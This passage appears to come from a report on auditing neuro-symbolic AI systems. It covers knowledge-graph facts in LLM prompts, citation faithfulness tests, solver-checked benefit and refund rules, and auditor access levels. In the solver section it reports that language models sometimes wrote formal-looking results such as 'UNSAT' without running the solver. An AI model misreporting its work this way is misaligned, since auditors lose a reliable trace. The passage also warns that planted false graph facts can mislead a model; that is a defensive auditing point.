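Some of the variables are hard to interpret. In the European loan model, the top reason for one consumer's low score was a combination of dwelling type and income, and the third was a combination of the consumer's age and the age of their oldest contract. Fixing the direction of the combined variable's effect doesn't fix the direction of income's effect, and the consumer still doesn't know what to change. An Equifax patent, *Optimizing automated modeling algorithms for risk assessment and generation of explanatory data*, applies the constraint to factors, which summarise groups of related variables and are not part of the network. Someone has to decide what each factor means before it can serve as a reason.

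Monotonicity also does not prevent discrimination. A model could satisfy the reasonable-sounding rule "a longer credit history may only raise the score" for every applicant and still give recent immigrants lower scores as a group, because they usually have short histories even if they repay reliably. An auditor would need to compare scores and repayments between groups to find this.

The assumed direction may also be wrong. NeuroDecision takes its directions from patterns in past data, but a variable's direction can reverse once other variables are taken into account. For example, larger loans may default less often overall because banks give them mainly to people with high incomes, even though a larger loan raises the risk at any given income. If an analyst looked only at the overall pattern, the constraint would fix the wrong direction for every applicant, and further training could not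 correct it. A list of variables and their directions would let a credit expert find such a mistake in minutes. Reason codes are a poor substitute because each applicant sees only four or five.

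## Language models given knowledge-graph facts in the prompt

A knowledge graph may hold millions of facts, so developers who want a language model to use one usually have a program select a few dozen facts for each question and put them in the prompt. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives retrieved material along with the question. An auditor can read exactly what the model received, but the model can still answer from its weights and cite a supplied fact that happens to agree.

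### From a question to a cited answer

The procedure usually has four steps:

1. **Find the entities.** A program or a language model matches the names in the question to entities in the graph.
2. **Select triples.** Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, take the shortest paths between these entities. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, instead train a graph neural network to choose the paths, because a short path can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, the question is which film with a character named Woodson starred Tupac. One path leads from Tupac to the film *Gridlock'd* through an acting role, and another leads there through a music recording.
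3. **Write the triples into the prompt.** The program turns them into short sentences, table rows or a formal notation, and adds an instruction on how to use them.
4. **Answer and cite.** The model writes an answer and, if the instruction requires it, lists the triples it used. In *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026), every supplied fact has an identifier that leads to a node in the graph, so a program can check the citations automatically.

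Supplying knowledge-graph facts in the prompt is said to make a system auditable because the facts stay outside the weights, so people can read them, correct a wrong one without retraining the model, and trace each one to its source. Balanos and colleagues, for example, store the source document and passage with every triple.

In *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation*, Saxena and Gaur (2026) argue that paths through a graph can turn retrieval from an opaque search for similar text into an accountable process. Gaur was also the first author of *Semantics of the Black-Box*, which made a similar claim about deep networks. The newer article is more cautious in one respect, because Saxena and Gaur concede that showing sources does not guarantee trustworthy reasoning. For example, a clinical system could retrieve the right guidelines and still recommend therapy before anyone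 has assessed the patient's risk.

### Right facts, unrelated facts and no facts

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, measured how much models' answers depend on the supplied facts. He gave six commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions about entities in Wikidata. For each question, he started with a database query written to return the right answer. He combined the facts the query uses, called the answer path, with other true facts about nearby entities to make a set of 50 triples. The experiment therefore tests what models do with well-chosen facts, not whether a program would find them.

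Canedo used two main prompts. The permissive prompt invites the model to combine the facts with its own knowledge. The strict prompt tells it to use only the facts provided and list the triples it used. In some runs he replaced the triples with those for a different question, and in others he supplied none. The scores are word-level F1, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Facts in the prompt | Permissive | Strict |
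|---|---|---|
| Right ones | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Those for another question | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |

The 0.299 comes from a third prompt, which simply told the models to answer to the best of their knowledge.

Both columns show that the answers depend heavily on the graph. Under the permissive prompt, the score falls by almost two thirds when the right facts are missing, and the remaining score comes from knowledge in the models' weights. With unrelated facts, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. Raman and colleagues found a much weaker dependence when they corrupted the graphs of older question-answering models.

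Most of the drop from 0.627 to 0.231 comes from losing the right facts, so it does not show that unrelated facts stop models from using what they have learned. A better test is to compare unrelated facts with no facts. That difference is only 0.068, and Canedo warns that the change of prompt could explain some or all of it. GPT-5 scored higher with unrelated facts than with none (0.387 against 0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with unrelated facts.

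Under the strict prompt, the models almost never gave a correct answer from memory when the right facts were missing. This is encouraging for auditing, but a model might still recall "Kampala" from its weights and output it only because a triple in the prompt mentions the same city. It would score well with the right facts and near zero without them, just like a model that reads its answer from the triple. Canedo's unrelated facts can't distinguish these cases because they don't contradict the remembered answer.

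In a further experiment, Canedo kept the answer path, which averages 23 of the 50 supplied triples, and replaced the rest with facts about something else. Across the four models he tested this way, the average score changed by only 0.003, and it barely changed on the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided. An auditor therefore learns little from the full list of supplied facts. The list includes everything the model could have used, but about half of it made no measurable difference to the answers.

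### Two warnings about the scores

In Canedo's results, graphs appear to help most with simple questions, but the data don't show whether longer reasoning or worse facts lowered the scores on the more complex ones. The questions that require one or two steps through the graph all come from the LC-QuAD collection, while those that require three or more all come from QALD. The supplied triples contained the complete answer for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions but only 16 of the 43 from QALD. For a question about the burial place of the poet Alexander Pope, the triples described Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond.

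Whether the prompt lets a model answer from memory also affects comparisons with models that have no graph. On the QALD questions, the models scored 0.270 with a graph and 0.427 without one. Canedo at first concluded that graphs interfere with longer reasoning, but retracted the finding because he had used the strict prompt with the graph and let the models answer from memory without it. When he used the strict prompt in both cases, the graph raised the score by 0.268 on three-step questions and 0.147 on four-step ones, though the second figure comes from 12 questions and could be due to chance.

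The other warning is that the difference between 0.627 and 0.579 reflects the scoring program more than the instruction forbidding the models to use their own knowledge. The strict prompt, which contains that instruction, requires a line that begins with "Answer:", while the permissive prompt lets the model answer in ordinary prose. Canedo's scoring program looks for that line first and has a backup method for prose. With the backup method on, the permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher. With it off, the strict prompt scored 0.039 higher on the same responses. Both differences were statistically significant. Comparisons within a column of the table don't have this problem, except for those involving the 0.299.

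### What a citation proves

Canedo also checked whether the triples the models cited were among those supplied, and on average about 85% were. He calls this measure evidence faithfulness, but a model that recalled its answer and then cited a matching triple would also score 100%.

The share of valid citations can also change independently of accuracy. When Canedo wrote the triples in Turtle, a formal notation, the models gave their most accurate answers but had the lowest share of valid citations, 80%. Asking for the evidence before the answer slightly improved the citations but made the answers slightly worse. With another notation, the share was initially 69% because the scoring program did not recognise citations written in it. The share rose to 84% after Canedo corrected the program.

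van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the answer, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. They looked for the cause of citations inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

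Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on the same name, such as "Uganda", appearing in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss restored over 90% of missing citations by amplifying the components they had identified, with almost no effect on the answers. This suggests that one process can determine whether the model cites while another produces the answer. The evidence comes from a single small model and mostly short factual questions, so other models may cite differently.

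### A remembered answer with a true citation

Suppose the prompt contains the triple (Kampala, capital of, Uganda) and the question asks for Uganda's capital. The model answers "Kampala" and cites the triple. Both the answer and the triple are true, but the model has taken the answer from its weights. An auditor could try four tests:

| Test | If the answer came from the triple | If it came from the weights |
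|---|---|---|
| Look up the cited triple | It is there | It is there |
| Ask another model whether the triple supports the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the triple and ask again | "Kampala" or no answer | "Kampala" or no answer |
| Change "Kampala" to "Gulu" in the triple and ask again | "Gulu" | "Kampala" |

Only the last test distinguishes a model that read the triple from one that answered from memory. Deleting the triple is unreliable because a model that read it the first time may then recall the answer from memory, while a model that answered from memory may decline to answer because the strict instruction forbids answering without facts.

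Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the substitution test on a large scale, with passages of text instead of triples. They put 800 questions to each of six models, which had 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Wherever a value such as a date appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it in the passages with a false one and asked again. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that gave a clear result came from memory. The four largest models gave citations for at least 89% of these remembered answers, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

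In the same experiments, tests that need less computation worked poorly. Abbas and colleagues measured how well each test distinguished remembered answers from the rest, using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. Programs that check whether a passage supports an answer did no better than guessing. A test that deletes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the answer becomes scored between 0.54 and 0.67.

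Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods. The best one measured how much the passages changed the probability of the exact word in dispute. Methods of this kind averaged 0.79, which they consider too low for practical use. They also point out that such a method detects what the model could have recalled rather than what it used.

A substitution test on a graph has to change every copy of the fact. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rate of remembered answers. In the Kampala example, the prompt might also contain the reverse triple (Uganda, capital, Kampala). If that triple is left unchanged, a model that answers from it would wrongly appear to have answered from memory.

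The rate of remembered answers also depends on how wrong the false value is. For one model with about 8 billion weights, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. An auditor should therefore report the size of the substitutions along with the rate.

The test also cannot, even in principle, reveal how the model computed its original answer. In the original run, the triple and the model's memory agree, so either would have been enough to produce "Kampala". The substitution makes them conflict and shows which one determines the new answer. If the model still answers "Kampala", its answer does not depend on the triple, which is what an auditor needs to know. van Dort and Heuss argue that nobody can establish faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone. That is right if faithfulness means the exact internal computation,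 but the substitution test is enough to establish whether the answer follows the supplied fact, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

### Deletion and a second model's verdict

To explain an answer, Balanos and colleagues remove an entity, a relation or a whole triple from the retrieved path, ask the question again, and tell the user which element's removal changed the answer most often. This took about 20 calls to the language model per question, compared with more than 60 for a method that deletes a few words at a time.

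The main example from Balanos and colleagues is a multiple-choice question about a baby whose kidneys failed to form. This left too little amniotic fluid, and the baby's lungs did not develop fully. The model must classify the case as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path runs from the underdeveloped lungs through persistent pulmonary hypertension to the lack of fluid, and the model's answer is "an association". When they remove pulmonary hypertension from the path, the answer changes to "a sequence". The system therefore presents pulmonary hypertension to the user as the most important condition for answering the question.

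Doctors call this condition the Potter sequence, so "a sequence" is the right answer, and the model gave it only after the supposedly most important fact was removed. The path also contains nothing about how to classify the case. Deletion showed that the answer was sensitive to this entity, but the explanation could easily lead a user to think that the entity supported the answer. Removing an entity also leaves a gap in the text that guides a further search for documents, so the answer can change for reasons unrelated to the missing fact.

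A simpler method is to ask another model whether an answer was based on the retrieved facts. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do this for each question their system got right, and on average it classified at least 90% of the answers as based on the facts. But the judge has access only to the text, not the computation, so it can establish only that the facts could have produced the answer. Without any graph, GPT-4o-mini found at least one correct answer to 63.8% of the questions in WebQSP, one of their two test collections. Many of the answers the judge accepted could therefore have come from memory.

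### Answers computed by a query

A system can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting a database query produce the answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) uses the example "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" In the paper's system, CCoR, the language model chooses a chain of relations from the award to its winners and from the winners to the directors they worked with, then a second chain for the remaining condition, nationality. A program runs both chains as a query on the graph and returns the directors who satisfy both.

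Earlier systems searched the graph for the directors but relied on the language model to determine their nationality. The model might wrongly classify Tom Hooper, who is British, as American and keep him on the list. Part of the answer would then come from the graph and part from incorrect information stored in the model.

Liu and colleagues measure this difference with the Knowledge Grounded Rate. An answer scores 1 if it comes entirely from a query, 0.5 if the model completes partial query results with its own knowledge, and 0 if it comes from the model's memory alone. The rate is the average score over all questions, so 60 answers from queries, 20 mixed answers and 20 from memory would give 0.70. The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini, in per cent, on WebQSP and on CWQ, a harder question set.

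| Method | WebQSP, F1 | WebQSP, grounded | CWQ, F1 | CWQ, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer, no graph | 46.4 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

Accuracy is poor evidence of grounding, because a model without any graph (first row) gets an F1 score of 46.4 on WebQSP, only about 11 points below a system that searches the graph.

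A score of 1 is stronger evidence than a citation, a deletion test or a judge's verdict, because the query takes its answer from the graph. An auditor can rerun the query, and the result will change if someone corrects Tom Hooper's nationality in the graph. But the language model still translates the question into relations. If it chose "place of birth" instead of "nationality", the query would answer a different question and still score 1.

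The measure has other weaknesses. It relies on the system's own record of which route it took, so an outsider has to trust that record or rerun the system. The value of 0.5 is a convention, and it applies both when the model judged one minor condition and when it worked out most of the answer. The measure also suits ordinary prompting badly, because when a model reads "Kampala" from a supplied triple, no query has produced the final answer, even though the answer may depend entirely on the graph.

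Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by the F1 score to get a single figure, Faithful-F1. This figure can hide the most important distinction, which is whether the right answers are the grounded ones or all come from memory. If half of a system's answers are right and half are grounded, the product is 0.25 in either case. An auditor should ask for the accuracy of each of the three kinds of answer separately.

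### False and missing facts

The more closely a model follows the supplied facts, the more damage a false triple can do. Canedo reports that the models gave no warning when the triples were wrong. He recommends controlling who can write to a graph as carefully as who can write to the prompt, because a false triple looks like any other fact and contains no suspicious instructions. He did not test an attack, since his wrong triples were true facts about other subjects and were not chosen to mislead.

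Some models flag facts in the prompt that contradict what they have learned. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the largest model's answers gave both the false value and the true one and cast doubt on the source in about 26% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B's answers did so in about 1%, and the smaller models' almost never did. A model can flag an error this way only if it has learned the true value. Models usually haven't learned the contents of a hospital's patient records or a company's internal data, so people have to find the errors in graphs of such data.

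Tracing a triple to its source helps an auditor check it, but the auditor still has to read the source. In the system by Balanos and colleagues, a language model extracted the triples from medical articles, so a triple may misstate the passage it came from. Their graph has more than 130,000 links, so an auditor could check only a sample, perhaps starting with the triples the system cites most often.

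Citations can also be true but incomplete. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an auditor might check: whether the whole graph supports a result, whether the facts recorded as its basis do, and whether the facts shown to the user do. The system answers with fixed queries and no language model, yet in its original version, two of 21 findings about company shares came without the trading volumes needed to confirm them. In the directors example, a system could cite a true triple for every collaboration but omit the one about nationality, so a reader could not tell from the evidence whether Tom Hooper belongs on the list.

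## Rules kept outside the network and checked by a solver

An auditor can rerun a database query, but queries mostly look up facts, and laws and company policies also contain rules with limits, conditions and exceptions. Some developers keep these rules in a file of logical formulas. A language model only translates each case into formulas, and a separate program, called a solver, checks them against the rules. This separates knowledge from weights more fully than putting facts in a prompt, because the solver does the reasoning instead of the language model. Most of the errors arise in the model's translation.

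A solver, which involves no training, searches for values of the variables that make all the formulas true at once. It returns SAT (satisfiable) if such values exist and UNSAT if it can prove that none do.

### From a benefits notice to formulas

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) applies this design to CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance programme. A county that refuses or ends someone's benefits must send a Notice of Action that explains the legal basis. The system checks whether that explanation fits the law, but does not examine how the county reached its decision.

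The encoded law is Division 63 of California's Manual of Policies and Procedures. A program first builds a vocabulary of variables, such as GrossIncome and HouseholdSize, from the terms in the regulations. It merges terms whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85. OpenAI's o1 model then translates each provision into an "if … then" formula, which the program stores with a citation. The model translates the notice with the same prompt and vocabulary. The facts come from published appeal decisions, because Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did not have the original case files.

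In one case, San Diego County ended the benefits of a man who lived alone, worked part-time and received unemployment benefits. The notice gave the reason that his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The solver received four things:

1. **The law.** Section 63-409.111 makes a household ineligible if its gross income is above the limit. As a formula, this is GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize) → not Applicant_Eligible.
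2. **The notice.** Its reasoning translates into the same formula.
3. **The facts.** The household has one member. Monthly wages of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30 add up to $2,678.41, and the limit is $2,082.
4. **The decision.** This is "not Applicant_Eligible".

All four can be true together, so the solver returned SAT. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then changed the decision to "eligible" and left the rest alone. The man's income still triggers the rule, which requires "not eligible", so the solver returned UNSAT. It also returned an unsatisfiable core, a small set of formulas that cannot all be true together. The stored citation linked this core to section 63-409.111.

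### Consistent with the rules or required by them

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla take SAT to mean that the notice can serve as a legally admissible justification, but SAT shows only that the decision doesn't contradict the formulas. If the county had ended the benefits of someone with an income of $1,000 and said that the income was too high, the published formulas would again give SAT, because the rule applies only to incomes above the limit and doesn't make everyone else eligible. The solver would catch the mistake if the claim that the income is too high were a separate statement, but the prompt asks o1 for a single implication, which makes no claim about this person's income.

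Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar service, Automated Reasoning checks, which verifies chatbot answers against a company's policy. According to *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, it labels a conclusion Valid if the rules require it, Satisfiable if they allow but don't require it, and Invalid if they exclude it. The table applies both methods to the CalFresh rule.

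| Monthly income | Decision | Consistency check | AWS category |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,678 | Not eligible | SAT | Valid |
| $2,678 | Eligible | UNSAT | Invalid |
| $1,000 | Not eligible | SAT | Satisfiable |
| $1,000 | Eligible | SAT | Satisfiable |

An auditor can reverse a decision and use any solver to check whether the rules and facts require the original decision, not just allow it. If the rules and facts are consistent with each other but become unsatisfiable (UNSAT) once "eligible" is added, they require a refusal. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reversed decisions only to test their system, but the same step would be useful in every check.

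### What the CalFresh tests measured

The tests used 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver checked each case twice, once with the county's decision (expected verdict SAT) and once with that decision reversed (expected verdict UNSAT). It gave the expected verdict every time in four of the areas and 90% of the time on student status. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report an overall accuracy of 97.7%.

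They also measured how well the core identified the provision behind the notice. F1 scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, although they report that the core consistently included the right provision. If it always did so in the income cases, a score of 0.51 means that only about a third of the provisions it named were correct, so an auditor would get a short list of provisions to check. A contradiction can also have several cores, so other lists may be possible.

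These results provide little evidence about the accuracy of the translation. Reversing the decision creates an obvious contradiction, and real notices are rarely wrong in such a simple way. The same model translated both the law and the notice. If it left out the same exception both times, the two formulas would agree, and the verdict would still count as correct. The tests don't include a separate error rate for translating the law into formulas.

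### What an auditor can do with the rule file

Some errors are visible in the published rules. One regulation requires any student to "meet at least one allowable exemption to be eligible". The formula is Applicant_IsStudent → Applicant_HasStudentExemption. It leaves out eligibility, so it means that every student has an exemption. If a county correctly refused a student without one, the facts would contradict the formula and the solver would return UNSAT. Student status was the only area with wrong verdicts, though this formula may not be the cause.

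The income formula omits an exception. According to the appeal decision, the gross income limit does not apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. If a county approved a 70-year-old with an income of $2,678, the solver would return UNSAT even if she met every test that applied to her. The citations also need checking, because the published rule file cites section 63-301.1 for the income rule, while the worked case cites 63-409.111.

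Anyone who compares the formulas with the regulations can find such mistakes and correct them without retraining a model, which is a large advantage over rules stored in a network's weights. For readers who don't know formal logic, AWS's service displays each rule in plain English, using fixed templates so that no language model can distort it.

The rules can also be versioned. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that customers save an unchangeable version of a policy before using it. Keeping versions matters for benefits rules because the limits change. The $2,082 limit applied from October 2019 to September 2020, so an auditor who reviewed the case with a later limit might reach a different verdict.

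Solvers can find contradictions between rules before anyone applies them. An and colleagues encoded Ryanair's refund policy. One rule denied a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another granted one to anyone denied boarding. A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated would therefore be both entitled to a refund and not entitled to one. The solver identified both conflicting rules. The original policy listed such exceptions in a later section, but the translation had not connected them to the general rule.

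In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), programs that analysed sets of rules found every planted structural fault. When code or prompts with 64 rules included one that could never apply, language models that reviewed them found it in only two or three of ten cases. But these checks concern only how rules fit together, so they can miss a wrong income limit in a rule that is consistent with all the others.

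An auditor can recheck a verdict by rerunning the solver on the saved formulas and facts. The developer must save the translation of each case as well as its text, because a language model may translate the same text differently next time. For Valid, Invalid and contradictory cases, the AWS service returns the relevant rules, so someone with a different solver can check the result.

### Errors in translation

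The design still has two learned steps: turning legal text into formulas, and matching the words and facts of a case to the right variables. The matching step resembles the grounding problem in neuro-symbolic predictors, except that its input is text, which an auditor can compare directly with the variables.

A solver can't detect a bad translation from its verdict alone. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, give an example in which a translation reverses "greater than" to "less than" and the solver still returns SAT. To find such errors, they compared each translation *s* with a reference formula *s*\*. The two are equivalent only if both of these are UNSAT:

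*s* and not *s*\*; *s*\* and not *s*

A translation is equivalent to the reference if the two formulas are true in exactly the same situations. The main test set contains 950 translations by language models and excludes any that failed to run or gave the wrong verdict. Of these 950, 260 (27%) were not equivalent to the reference. Because of the exclusions, this is not an overall error rate, and some of the 260 may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text. Still, the result shows that a correct verdict is poor evidence of a correct translation.

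Singh and colleagues trained a language model to recognise the faulty translations without a reference translation. It achieved an AUC of 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a method that compares five repeated translations. The model would help an auditor decide which formulas to read first, but it is another learned component that can be wrong.

Real contracts are harder. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on deciding whether a statement follows from a clause in a non-disclosure agreement, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the second column, the model translated the text into formulas and then worked out the answer itself. In the third, the solver Z3 computed the answer.

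| Model | Text only | Model reasons from formulas | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Always choosing the most common answer would score 48%, so the solver was useful with only two of the models. Its logic was sound, but the formulas it received were often wrong or incomplete. With Claude, wrong verdicts explain about 12 of the 25.5 points lost, and the rest were probably cases where the generated code gave no usable verdict. Those failures are easy to notice, unlike a wrong verdict from code that runs.

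*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same problem with a model from January 2024. Three of four attempts to turn norms into code passed as correct but were wrong. One concerned the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a difference of 400 kilometres in height counted as zero. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to test the code with cases that would expose any that remain.

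People can write the formulas by hand instead. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that US companies already build similar logic programs into consumer tax software, but acknowledges that expecting people to translate whole legal codes by hand is a limiting assumption.

### Amazon's figures

To reduce translation errors, AWS has three language models translate each of a chatbot's answers. A solver compares the translations, and by default the service gives a verdict only if all three agree. The following percentages are AWS's own figures, from an unpublished test set of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, with each answer checked three times. Language models had translated the policies, and nobody had corrected those translations.

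| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 98.4 | 92.2 | 28.0 |
| Three matching translations | 99.4 | 94.4 | 14.9 |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 98.2 | 92.4 | 32.4 |

An and colleagues define soundness as 100% minus the share of all checks that wrongly approve an answer. The service wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 checks, so its soundness was 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers in total, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. They defend the low recall by arguing that a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to an employee.

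AWS's advertising is less careful. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In An and colleagues' test, the service approved 14.9% of the correct answers. Its overall accuracy was 42.4%, and the figure above 99% was for soundness.

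Human review of the Ryanair formulas improved the results. Two of 13 approvals were wrong before the corrections, but none of 20 was wrong after several hours of work, and recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. However, 20 approvals are too few to establish a very low error rate, and about two-thirds of the test questions had been used in making the corrections.

Even a correct proof covers only what the policy's variables describe. AWS's documentation gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may classify this statement as valid.

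### Symbolic traces and written rationales

In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) explain why auditors should treat a solver's record differently from a language model's account of its reasoning. Their position paper reports no experiments but uses the example of a drug factory that has found contaminated raw material. A written process model determines that the next step is to classify the problem's severity. A language model reads the reports and chooses minor, major or critical. Another program checks that the answer is one of these three and that "critical" triggers a notice to the regulator.

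The symbolic trace records which step ran, which rule allowed it and which checks it passed. Rombach and colleagues call such a trace faithful by construction, because the programs that carry out the process also produce the record. The language model's rationale for choosing "minor", like chain-of-thought text, may be a reconstruction made afterwards. Rombach and colleagues propose that audit records mark which parts the structure guarantees and which are the model's best effort.

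Experiments by Wang and colleagues show how easily a solver's output can be confused with a language model's imitation of it. When asked to classify statements by running the logic, all five models sometimes reported formal-looking results without having run it, and some of these results contradicted the solver's on the same formulas. Yet four of the five models scored no more than two points below their text-only accuracy, and all five were more accurate than the solver. A developer who chose by accuracy would therefore prefer the language model, even though it gives no reliable trace. An auditor should ask for the solver's own log, since a model can write "UNSAT" without running a solver.

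A solver's trace also explains only what the solver did. The CalFresh system's trace shows how the solver checked the notice, not why the county ended the benefits. If a neural network had ended the man's benefits because of his postcode and the county had then cited his income, the notice would still pass. The trace explains the decision only if the solver's result determines it.

### Terms that require judgement

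Some ambiguities can be settled once, when a policy is translated into a formula. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify. The airline can decide this and add the answer to the formula. With open-textured terms such as "reasonable", however, someone has to judge how they apply to each new case. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system for turning policies into rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

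The San Diego case depends on such a term. California counts only income that a recipient "reasonably anticipates" receiving. A state letter defines this as income that the recipient and the county find "reasonably certain", which replaces one open term with another. The man testified that his unemployment benefits might stop that month. If the county could not reasonably anticipate them, his countable income would be $728.11, well below the limit. The same formula would then no longer require the county to end his benefits.

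Legal experts may disagree about less obvious assumptions too. One contract clause in Wang and colleagues' data allows the use of confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A solver cannot conclude from this that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, unless it is also given the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer might take that assumption for granted. Two annotators using a strict definition of "follows" agreed on 81% of the examples and disagreed mostly about whether a clause gave enough support for a statement.

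A developer could replace "reasonably anticipated" with a fixed test, such as three months of past payments, but that would change the law. A language model could make the judgement while extracting the facts, but the auditor would then see only the total income, not the decision to include the unemployment benefits. A better design gives the judgement its own variable and records who set it and on what evidence. The man could then challenge that entry, and an auditor could reverse it and rerun the solver to see whether the outcome depended on it. A hearing officer would still have to decide which value was right.

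## What outside auditors are allowed to see

An auditor can rerun a solver only if the developer hands over the formulas. The auditor also needs a way to load a changed copy of the knowledge graph to test whether the model uses it, and has to see a concept's values to check what the concept means. Developers usually control all three. From late 2027, EU law will give some outside assessors access to training data and, as a last resort, to the trained model. But the companies that sell high-risk systems will assess most kinds themselves.

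### One system at four levels of access

Suppose a hospital uses software to sort family doctors' referral letters into urgent and routine. One network reads a letter and estimates which named concepts apply, such as "unexplained weight loss". A program looks up those concepts in a medical knowledge graph, which contains triples such as (unexplained weight loss, warning sign of, cancer). A second network combines the concepts, the triples and the letter's text into a decision.

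An auditor who can only send queries can submit test letters and read the decisions. If adding "she has lost ten kilos without dieting" changes the decision from routine to urgent, the software's behaviour is consistent with the triple, but the second network could have learned the same association from old letters. Queries are better at exposing unstated influences. If changing only the patient's postcode changes the decision, the postcode is influencing it, whatever the developer has written down.

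If the developer also provides the graph, a cancer specialist can check it for false triples and missing warning signs. But the software may ignore the graph's contents, as Raman and colleagues' question-answering model largely did on one test. Comparing the graph with query results doesn't establish whether the software uses it, because a result that agrees with the graph may still come from the network's weights, and a result that disagrees may mean that something else in the letter outweighed the triple.

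To find out whether the decisions depend on particular triples, the auditor has to change the file and rerun the software on the same letters. In one copy, weight loss becomes a warning sign of a harmless condition. In another, a runny nose becomes a warning sign of cancer. If the decisions stay the same both times, they do not depend on these triples. The auditor doesn't need the network's weights for this test. If the first change affects letters that mention only a poor appetite, the network may be reporting weight loss where there is none. If most of the urgent letters stay urgent with an empty graph, something other than the graph is driving those decisions.

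Full access adds the weights, the training data and the concept labels, which record the warning signs that doctors found in each training letter. The auditor can compare these labels with the network's estimates to check whether the "unexplained weight loss" estimate tracks that warning sign. An auditor who can see the estimates could also make this comparison by labelling a fresh sample of letters. With the weights, the auditor can hold every concept fixed, change the rest of the letter and see whether the decision changes. The training data can help the auditor choose what to change. If most of the urgent letters came from one clinic, for example, the auditor would test the effect of its letterhead.

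| Access | Is the assumption in writing? | Does the output depend on it? | Do the symbols mean what they say? | Does anything unstated matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | No answer | No answer | No answer | Can find examples |
| Queries and the knowledge file | Yes or no | No answer | No answer | Can find examples |
| Replacing the file and rerunning | Yes or no | Yes or no, for the cases tested | Clues | Can estimate how much |
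| Weights, training data and labels as well | Yes or no | Yes or no, for the cases tested | Yes or no, for a labelled sample | Can find more, but not rule it out |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access allows only queries, grey-box access includes some internal values, and white-box access covers all the weights and allows further training. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. A graph file would belong with the documents, but the ability to rerun the system with a changed file doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. An auditor should ask for that ability explicitly, because a developer could provide complete documentation without it.

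### Why queries may not be enough

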